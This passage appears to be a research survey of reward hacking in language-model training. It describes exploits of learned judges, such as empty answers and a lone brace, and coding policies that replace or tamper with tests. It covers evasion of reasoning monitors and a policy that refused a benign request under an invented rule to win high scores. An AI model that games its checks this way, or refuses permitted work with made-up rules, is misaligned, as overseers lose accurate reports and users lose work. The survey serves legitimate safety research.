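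Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with the larger xVerify in the hybrid. At the seven checkpoints they list, up to step 550, the gap between training reward and reference reward never exceeded 0.0036, or about 4 answers in 1,000. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, reached 21.7 percent. The best of the earlier DeepScaleR runs had reached 20.4 percent, but the contest's 30 problems are too few to show which run was better.

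They offer two explanations. An answer can steer the text that a generative verifier writes before its verdict, as the brace did. Training only on verdicts may also teach a verifier to ignore surface features. The first explanation conflicts with ByteDance's claim that longer reasoning makes hacking harder, and the attack results allow a rough check. They include DeepSeek's reasoning models and Qwen's ordinary instruction-tuned models, which also reason but more briefly. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the base model behind each reasoning model, so one can pair each with the Qwen model built on the same base:

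| Parameters | Fakes accepted by the Qwen model | Fakes accepted by the DeepSeek reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 23.7% | 12.3% |
| 7 billion | 22.8% | 8.6% |
| 14 billion | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 32 billion | 2.6% | 1.8% |

The reasoning model did better at every size, which supports ByteDance. xVerify's advantage therefore probably comes more from its training method or data than from the absence of reasoning. Since both discriminative verifiers belong to the same family, the experiment cannot separate the effect of verifier type from the effect of training.

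### Checking the reference reward

The reference reward in these experiments also came from a model, GPT-4o. To check it, two people graded 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets, using the same instructions. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These seem to have been ordinary answers, so the check does not show how well GPT-4o grades exploits such as a lone brace. The fall in benchmark accuracy is better evidence that the hacking was real, because it does not depend on how GPT-4o grades the exploits.

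Some newer experiments use a program as the reference. *PROBE* (2026) uses GRPO to train an auditor to get AI agents to break their operating rules, and a language-model judge supplies part of the auditor's reward. During training, the number of times the judge flagged an agent for changing data without asking for confirmation rose from 133 to 302. A program that checked for the same violation confirmed none of these cases.

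*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closest to the ideal design. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model against several flawed verifiers while an exact program scored every output. The flaws imitated common shortcuts, such as checking only the outcome, using outdated rules or asking a language model to judge. The language-model judge did no harm, and neither did other verifiers whose errors left the ranking of outputs intact. This fits the theorem by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is safe if it ranks policies as the true reward does. The harm came from verifiers that were too lenient. One lowered the policy's true reward in every repeat of the experiment, and a second, built differently, did more harm. In this experiment, leniency predicted the damage better than whether the verifier was a model or a program.

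An experiment can also keep the generator fixed and vary only how many candidate outputs the verifier chooses from. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) did this for program synthesis, selecting the candidate program with the best score. As the number of candidates grew, its measure of the learned verifiers' soundness fell from 0.94 to 0.32, while results with an exact executable verifier kept improving. No training took place, so the drop in soundness came from selection alone.

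### Using a reward model within limits set by rules

A hybrid verifier can fail through its learned part even if its rules are sound. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, leaves some checks to a language model. During training, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the text of its actions, which overwhelmed the judge so that it accepted wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

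Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, give the learned part less power. Their method, HERO, first applies a rule that accepts or rejects each answer. A reward model then ranks the answers within each group. If s runs from 0 for the group's lowest score to 1 for its highest, the reward before a further weighting by problem is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the rule rejects the answer} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the rule accepts it} \end{cases}$$

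With α and β at 0.05, a rejected answer earns at most 0.05 and an accepted one at least 0.95, so the reward model's score cannot raise a rejected answer above an accepted answer to the same problem. In the hybrid that Huang and colleagues used, by contrast, a rejected answer could still earn full reward if it fooled the model.

A static test shows why Tao and colleagues wanted the rule to take precedence over the reward model. On 750 answers to problems whose answers are hard to check, the best rule accepted 68 percent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The reward model, at its most lenient setting, accepted 92 percent of the correct answers and 46 percent of the wrong ones. The difference between these rates, T − F, was 0.68 for the rule and 0.45 for the reward model.

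They trained a Qwen model with four billion parameters on 2,000 problems that the rule could check easily, and separately on 2,000 that it could not. They then measured accuracy on test problems of both kinds:

| Source of reward | Easy training problems: easy tests | Easy training problems: hard tests | Hard training problems: easy tests | Hard training problems: hard tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
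| None (the starting model) | 48.2 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| General-verifier | 58.6 | 58.4 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 58.1 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 56.8 | 56.5 |

Here "easy" and "hard" refer to checking the answer. Tao and colleagues classed a training problem as hard if the rule rejected a generated answer to it, so the hard group probably includes problems that were difficult to solve rather than to check. Training on the hard group with the rule alone left accuracy on the easy tests slightly below its starting level, presumably because so few answers earned any reward.

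HERO did best in every column, though its lead was less than two points on the easy tests after training on hard problems. The method of combining the signals mattered, since simple weighted averages of the rule and the reward model reached at most 58.7 on the easy tests, barely above the rule alone. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

The reward model on its own was much less stable than the table suggests. In separate training curves for hard problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, fell from about 75 percent at step 50 to below 20 percent at step 100 and almost zero by step 150. On problems the rule could check, training with the same reward model raised accuracy to about 80 percent without a collapse. Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model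 was itself trained on problems with checkable answers.

The 55.1 for the reward model after training on hard problems must therefore come from an earlier checkpoint or another run, unless it was miscopied. That is possible because the same four benchmark scores behind it also appear in the paper's results for a mixture of easy and hard problems.

Under HERO, the reward model still influences training where the rule is least useful. If the rule rejects all eight answers to a problem, their rewards still range from −0.05 to 0.05. GRPO as DeepSeek wrote it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the small scale. With evenly spread scores, the top answer would have an advantage of about 1.5, close to the 1.7 for a correct answer when 4 of 16 pass. The reward model alone would determine what the policy learns from that problem.

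Tao and colleagues count these extra comparisons as a benefit, and their results support this. Giving finer grades to only the rejected answers raised accuracy on one set of hard-to-check problems from 62.2 to 68.4 percent. Their detailed curve for HERO shows no collapse in 300 steps, but it comes from training on easy problems, where groups with no accepted answer should be rarer.

### Judges that watch a web page run

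Web pages seldom have a reference answer, so the front-end experiment in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) varied what the judge could see. Static judges worked from source code and screenshots, while the interactive judge described earlier also saw a browser operate the page. The team had a model plan all the clicks in advance because deciding them one at a time would have cost more and let errors accumulate.

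The policy padded its style sheets and scripts only under the static judges. Under the interactive judge, its code length stayed stable and its test scores were higher. The Qwen Team attributes this to the reward coming from the page's behaviour while running, which padding does not improve. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the interactive judge also read the source code and could in principle have favoured longer files. The paper shows the result as training curves, in which growing code length is the main sign of gaming.

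Before training, static judges had ranked eight models on 671 web tasks, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 with human rankings. But they agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual comparisons. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides these errors, but GRPO compares outputs within a group, so the errors affect what the policy learns.

Human evaluators confirmed one benefit of the interactive judge. The Qwen Team used it to choose the best of four outputs as training examples for an intermediate model, and that model's human evaluation score rose from 78 to 84. This was a single round of selection, which gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit a judge than continued reinforcement learning.

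### Small models and known answers

Most of these experiments used policies with four to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest current models. A larger policy might discover exploits that these missed. Huang and colleagues interpret the untuned verifier's good run as a case where the policy failed to find the exploits. Their runs and the main runs by Tao and colleagues also had no penalty for drifting from a reference model. A penalty might have delayed the collapses, though the experiments don't show by how much.

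The tasks were mainly mathematics and code, and most of the verifiers had a reference answer. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier for a learned judge than deciding whether an essay or medical advice is good. Judges without a reference answer can also differ widely, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found with a weak and a strong judge. These comparisons leave out behaviour logs and user reactions because collecting them requires people to use the outputs, so testing them against a reward model requires a trial in a live product.

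## Experiments that train against learned judges

Many learned judges have no reference answer to compare with. A typical one predicts which of two replies a person would prefer, which no hand-written program can do. Developers had often seen policies exploit such judges before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the damage grows with training.

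Human labels were too expensive for this experiment, so a reward model with six billion parameters replaced human labellers. Its preferences between pairs of answers were used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 policy was then optimised against one of the smaller models, while the six-billion-parameter model supplied the reference reward. The optimisation used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest.

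With both methods, the training reward kept rising while the reference reward rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the reference reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a is the early gain and b is the rate at which the reward model's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

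Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Reference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reference reward peaks at d = a/2b, or about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, a third of the gain is lost, and with about 24 million, the chosen answer would be no better than one picked at random. For reinforcement learning, the reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, it reaches 1.36 at d = 2.7 and falls back to zero at d = 7.4.

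Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with six billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty for drifting from the starting model worked like stopping early, because the reference reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

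They also used the formula to estimate how much it would help to replace the reward model during training with one trained on fresh data. If the constants stay the same each time and the distances add up, k rounds raise the final reference reward by b·d·log k. In the reinforcement learning example, four rounds would raise it from 1.36 to about 3.2. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

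The same model wrote the labels and supplied the reference reward, so the experiment measures only the gap between a small reward model and its teacher. Human labellers also make mistakes that a policy can exploit.

### How much the preference data can support

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data hardly favour one over the other. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have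 made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, and with the KL divergence held to at most K, the expected gain is at most

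$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where q is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The best of m random draws from a bell curve lies roughly σ√(2 log m) above the average, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. However a developer turns the comparisons into a reward model, the policy cannot do better than pick the best of those.

The logarithm makes progress very slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, raises √log M by only about 40 percent. In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied both the labels and the reference, and the peak gain followed the predicted shape closely. For the smallest judge, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence supports slow growth in general more strongly than the square root in particular. They also selected from, or reweighted,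 a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per prompt instead of training a policy, so no policy could learn to write answers that the original model would almost never produce.

### Attacking a reward model before training on it

One popular defence is to train several reward models and lower the reward when they disagree. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) report that, in earlier work, such ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it. They explain that disagreement between two reward models was informative about quality only on strange answers, where the correlation was −0.70. On ordinary answers there was almost no correlation (−0.05), so penalising disagreement adds noise to most of training.

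In one experiment, researchers used disagreement between two reward models to search for exploits. They trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target model scored above average and the second model scored very low. The attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion parameters. Answers with no punctuation, or with random text in the middle, got high scores.

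In a synthetic test like Gao's, the attacker found, for every test prompt, an answer that the target reward model scored highly but the reference model placed in roughly the bottom 5 percent. A policy trained in the ordinary way against the target, for three times the best number of steps, produced such answers on 1.3 percent of prompts. A reward model can therefore have many more weaknesses than ordinary training exposes in that time.

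Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data as rejected examples and trained the reward model again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the repaired reward model for three times as many steps as usual without visible hacking. The repairs targeted only one method of attack, though, so a different one might still succeed.

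*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for policies with three and eight billion parameters. Those trained on hardened reward models drifted less from the starting model, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. A related method trains the reward model to give low scores to the current policy's outputs. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that lowering scores too much also undervalues good policies, so training does not select them.

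### Weak and strong judges with the same rubric

A rubric gives a judge less freedom than a request for an overall score, because it breaks the task into weighted yes-or-no criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a seven-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and scientific questions, with a separate rubric for each question. The runs differed only in the judge that applied the rubric.

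The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent of the criteria in each field. The panel also supplied the reference reward.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejected four, the rate would be 40 percent. A criterion doesn't count towards the rate if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

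Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. By the end, according to the panel, most of what the policy was newly rewarded for was missing from its answers. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak judge, which agrees with Gao's finding that policy size made little difference.

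HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, provided an outside check. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. A test suite could not have produced that improvement, because a program cannot check whether medical advice is complete and sensible.

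The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong judge, but both made the same kinds of errors. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it, inferred statements that the answer did not contain, or accepted something that was only on the same general topic as the criterion. The proportion of each kind hardly differed between the judges or changed during training.

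### A correctly applied rubric that rewards worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked the panel to compare the policy trained on medical questions under the strong judge with the original model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The same panel made both comparisons, so mistakes in applying the rubric cannot be the main explanation for the reversal.

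The trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the answers grew longer and included more claims, and more of those claims were false. This evidence is correlational, and a run with reweighted rubrics would better test whether the rubrics' weighting caused these changes.

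The HealthBench gain may partly reflect a policy that has learned to include more, because HealthBench's own rubrics give about three quarters of their weight to things an answer should contain. A stronger judge still reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on scientific questions.

All these figures come from single runs, and the reference is a panel of models that may share some weaknesses with the judges. The panel members agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but this is weaker evidence that their overall preferences are reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no outside judge. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without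 the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's reward stopped improving.

### Judges without an answer key

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) replaced the panel with a program that compared final answers with known solutions, so an answer's wording could not affect the result. The model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and judged them itself without seeing the solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Zhou used the program only for the audit.

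After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers had become more convincing. Those that passed were tidy and rather short, with arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou used the exact answers as the reward and changed nothing else, the judge's pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

In the earlier notation (p for accuracy, T and F for the true- and false-positive rates), the gap between pass rate and accuracy is

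$$pT + (1-p)F - p = (1-p)F - p(1-T) \le 1 - p$$

For any judge, the gap between its pass rate and the policy's accuracy is at most one minus the accuracy, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1. Training came close to this limit when the policy started at 21 percent accuracy, with the gap reaching 0.74 against a limit of 0.79. When the policy could reason before answering, it was right 84 percent of the time on a similar set of problems, and the gap was only 0.09. As with resampling, the danger is greatest on problems that the policy seldom solves, which is also where developers most want training to help.

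Combining judges did not help much. Zhou tried a rule that accepted an answer only if judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. After training, this ensemble still accepted 55 percent of wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65 percent on average. Zhou attributes the failure to a blind spot that the judges share, but this explains only part of it. Each judge accepted most wrong answers on its own, so even three independent judges with the same error rates would all have accepted 47 percent. When the model was trained directly against the ensemble, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent.

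When told to recompute the problem, the judge still accepted 72 percent of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1.2 percent. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge makes the same mistake, so if the judge reaches its answer independently, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7 percent. In a further experiment, Zhou trained the policy against a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy didn't improve.

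The judge's own answer serves as the answer key, so the method works only if a program can match final answers and the judge can solve the problems. Here the judge and the policy were the same model, but the judge solved 93 percent of the problems and the policy about 20 percent, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. A developer training a policy at full strength would seldom have a judge so much more accurate than the policy. In a test on programming problems, where the judge chose among 16 candidates, committing to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with eight billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

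Zhou also repeated the original experiment with a Gemma model as both policy and judge. The five runs differed only in their random seed, but three showed the inflation and two did not. A single run without inflation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

### Answers with no content

The lone brace in Huang's experiment fooled a judge that had the reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw the same kind of failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. When a training run collapsed, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked them correct even though it also had the reference answer.

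They then gave ten such responses, including a colon and a blank space, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
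| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 empty openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

General-verifier's worst case was the string "Thought process:", which it accepted as a correct answer on 87 percent of AIME problems. Yet no policy hacked this verifier in any of Huang's three training runs. The weakness was probably present during those runs, but the policies did not find it.

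Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge in the table with added examples, which were model-written solutions cut to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. These examples did not include the ten test responses. The judge's agreement with human graders stayed high (kappa 0.90). Most of the protection, however, came from the ordinary tuning in the row above. Tuning alone does not guarantee protection, since Huang's tuned verifier became easier to fool on average.

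Other remedies were less dependable. Within the Qwen family, medium-sized judges gave the best balance of accuracy and resistance, and the largest were among the easiest to fool. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced how often the 72-billion-parameter judge was fooled, from an average of 67 percent to 51 percent, but raised the average for the 7-billion-parameter judge from 13 to 40 percent. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions helped much more in mathematics, where the larger judge's rate on one set fell from 79 to 3 percent, than on general reasoning questions, where it fell only from 62 to 50 percent. A judge that sees the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the reference, and accept whatever the policy wrote. On general reasoning questions, however, judges often need the question to make sense of an answer.

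In *Gaia2*, an agent also overwhelmed the judge with a message that had no real content, though a far more elaborate one. The benchmark simulates a smartphone, and its verifier checks every action that changes something, with exact comparisons for items such as email addresses. In search tasks the only such action is the final message to the user, so the result depends almost entirely on the judge. In one case the agent had to name the contact with whom the user had the most appointments. It sent nested template code that looked as if it would compute the name, and the judge accepted it.

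In the follow-up runs, a style check stopped code from appearing in messages to users. The check was a second question to the judge, worded the same for every task. It presumably worked because code is easy to recognise as out of place in such messages. It would not catch a wrong name in a well-written sentence.

The exact comparisons still helped. On 450 human-labelled trajectories, 99 percent of those the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for a language model that received all the criteria at once and judged alone. Like the answers in Huang's static test, these trajectories are a better test of ordinary errors than of how well a verifier holds up when a model is trained against it.

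### Judges that reason, and a reference that fails

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated Gao's design in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference, scoring answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning, and then used these models as judges to train three policies on general requests.

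The table shows how well each judge agreed with the reference on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and how the reference reward changed as policies trained against that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference reward in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaks and falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference model | 89.7 | Peaks and falls |
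| 4B, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Peaks and falls |
| 4B, first trained on the reference model's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, first trained on the reference model's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Agreement before training did not predict whether a judge would lead to hacking. The judge with the highest agreement did, while a much smaller one with lower agreement did not appear to. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent it either. Longer reasoning helped, as a judge that used about 1,000 tokens of reasoning produced stronger policies, by the reference model's scores, than judges trained to use about 40 or 200. On these numbers, reasoning judges would seem to solve the problem, but they require at least as much computing power as the policy.

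When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that a Llama policy model with eight billion parameters had refused to write 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. It cited a platform rule against writing text, then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that forbade exactly this request. The reference model gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to describe the trick.

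The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, this policy scored 89.6 percent for creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 percent. Another policy, trained against a judge that compares answers in pairs, learned a similar trick and scored 90.8 percent for creative writing and 86.2 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts.

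Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that their curves might break down once policies could. In Liu's experiment, the curve showed no fall because the exploit also fooled the reference model. The judges that led to this result had learned from the reference model's reasoning and may have picked up its blind spots. But GPT-4.1 was fooled too, without any such connection, which suggests that some blind spots are common to many models.

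When the training reward rises but a stronger model's score falls, the policy is probably hacking the reward. When both rise, the answers may be better, or the policy may have found an exploit that raises both scores. Most of the evidence that a remedy for learned judges works is ambiguous in this way, including the finding that a language-model judge prefers policies trained on hardened reward models. Zhou's audit avoids the ambiguity by using problems with known answers. Liu and colleagues resolved it by inspecting 100 examples by hand and finding that the policy had used the same strategy in all of them.

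## Training runs that exploited code execution rewards

Policies trained on test results also find exploits. In most published cases, the policy alters or bypasses the tests, finds a finished answer it can access, or writes code that passes the tests without solving the general problem. Isolating the grader prevents tampering with the tests but not the other exploits.

### Replacing the tests

*Steering RL Training*, an open-source benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, shows that a small model can quickly learn to tamper with its grading. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems and left one mistake in the grading code. If the policy's answer defined a function with the same name as the one that would run the tests, the policy's function replaced the real one. The prompt named the test function but did not mention that it could be replaced.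 Developers could easily make the same mistake by loading the tests before the policy's code.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its answers. If each training step used 256 answers, as the stated batch size suggests, such an answer appeared once every four or five steps. That was often enough for the policy to learn the hack, and in every run it was exploiting the loophole regularly within about 100 steps. After 200 steps, it gave a wrong solution and used its own tests to pass it on 79 percent of evaluation attempts. On another 14 percent, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used different names for the test function, so the policy had done more than memorise a line of code.

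Late in some runs, correct solutions became rarer. The reward did not prevent this, because an answer that replaces the tests earns the same score whether or not its solution works.

Some of these answers could come from confusion about the test function's purpose, the kind of ambiguity Hoang warned about. The benchmark includes two single-run checks on this. A prompt explaining that the tests raise an error on failure reduced hacking to about 21 percent. Another prompt stated that defining the function would overwrite the grading, and the policy still learned to do it. Confusion may therefore explain part of the 79 percent, but not all of it.

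Rewards for speed can be exploited in similar ways. In 2025 Sakana AI published GPU code that its AI CUDA Engineer had generated, using running time as the score. Outside readers found that some of the code bypassed the correctness check, and Sakana acknowledged an exploit in its evaluation code. The system used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but both methods can exploit a flawed score in much the same way.

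### From faked tests to other misconduct

Developers of far larger models have also reported tampering, including Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025). *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings from that paper and others: coding agents overwrote unit tests, changed scoring functions, deleted the checks inside tests, and ended programs early to get a passing score.

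Models can learn during training to evade a monitor that reads their written reasoning and penalises plans to cheat. *Steering RL Training* cites OpenAI's work, the standard warning against such penalties, as evidence of this. Google reported a related problem in October 2026. A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning made the model disclose fewer shortcuts, though it did not necessarily take fewer.

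In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether a policy that learns to fake test results also misbehaves elsewhere. The policy could exploit their programming environments in three ways: making every comparison come out equal, ending the program before the tests checked anything, and changing the test report to "passed". After learning to fake results, the policy also misbehaved in ways unrelated to tests, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

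Two measures reduced the spread. One was a penalty based on a perfect detector of the exploits. The other, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to allow or even request the exploit, and developers remove those instructions before deployment. Using a permitted exploit is not disobedience, so training should do less to reinforce disobedience in general. But the model still practises the exploit throughout training, and according to *Steering RL Training*, the Anthropic study did not investigate whether the finished model kept using it.

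Few outsiders can repeat an experiment on a company's production system. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* makes such work easier to repeat by using open-source environments that contain the same three exploits. It tracks how often the policy hacks and how often its reasoning contains words related to hacking.

### Answers left within reach

Programming tasks made from real software often contain traces of their own solution. Cursor generated many of its training tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. The policy had to rebuild the feature, and the feature's tests provided the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cases in which the policy recovered information that the deletion should have removed. In one, it found a type checker's leftover cache, worked out the file format and read the deleted function's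 signature. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor says such workarounds became more sophisticated as the model became more capable.

A policy that earns rewards by searching for old copies of code gets little practice at writing new code, which is the skill developers use these tasks to teach. The recovered code may still have been correct, so accepting it was not necessarily a grading error. A programmer who had lost a source file might well look for an old copy too.

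Research can be hard to distinguish from cheating. The agent in Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* searched web archives and package registries for reference solutions, which the company considered a problem even when the search failed. On another task, the agent found a small program on its author's website that solved a similar problem, and drew on it without copying it directly. Poolside was unwilling to call this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering.

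The Qwen Team tried to remove such traces before training. It deleted from each repository's history any change made after the original bug fix, and cut off the network for tasks that did not need it. *The Verification Horizon* then reports how often trajectories showed each suspicious behaviour, and how often those trajectories passed:

| Behaviour | Share of trajectories | Passed the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
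| All trajectories | – | 60.0% |
| Fitted the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searched the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Wrote the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampered with the test machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looked up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieved a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampered with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two behaviours that sought an answer from elsewhere were associated with a higher pass rate than average. The Qwen Team believes the hardened environment explains this, and it may, but policies may also resort to tampering mainly when they are stuck. Tampering would then be associated with failure even if it sometimes helped. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found a similar pattern in finished models, which searched for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment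 contained none.

The 12-point lead for retrieving solutions is also only an association, for the same reason. Retrieval helps by more than 12 points if policies search for answers mostly on hard problems, and by less if bugs with easy-to-find fixes are also easier to solve. Retrieval was so rare that even if it caused the whole difference, it added only about half a percentage point to the overall pass rate. Further training could still make it more common.

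### A monitor that also defines "clean"

To counter this, the Qwen Team added a monitor that checks the full record of each trajectory, including commands, network requests and edited files, for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the web page of the original fix. When it finds a match, the training algorithm penalises individual tokens. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model reads a sample of recent trajectories, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. Any new trick that keeps recurring goes on the list for the next stretch.

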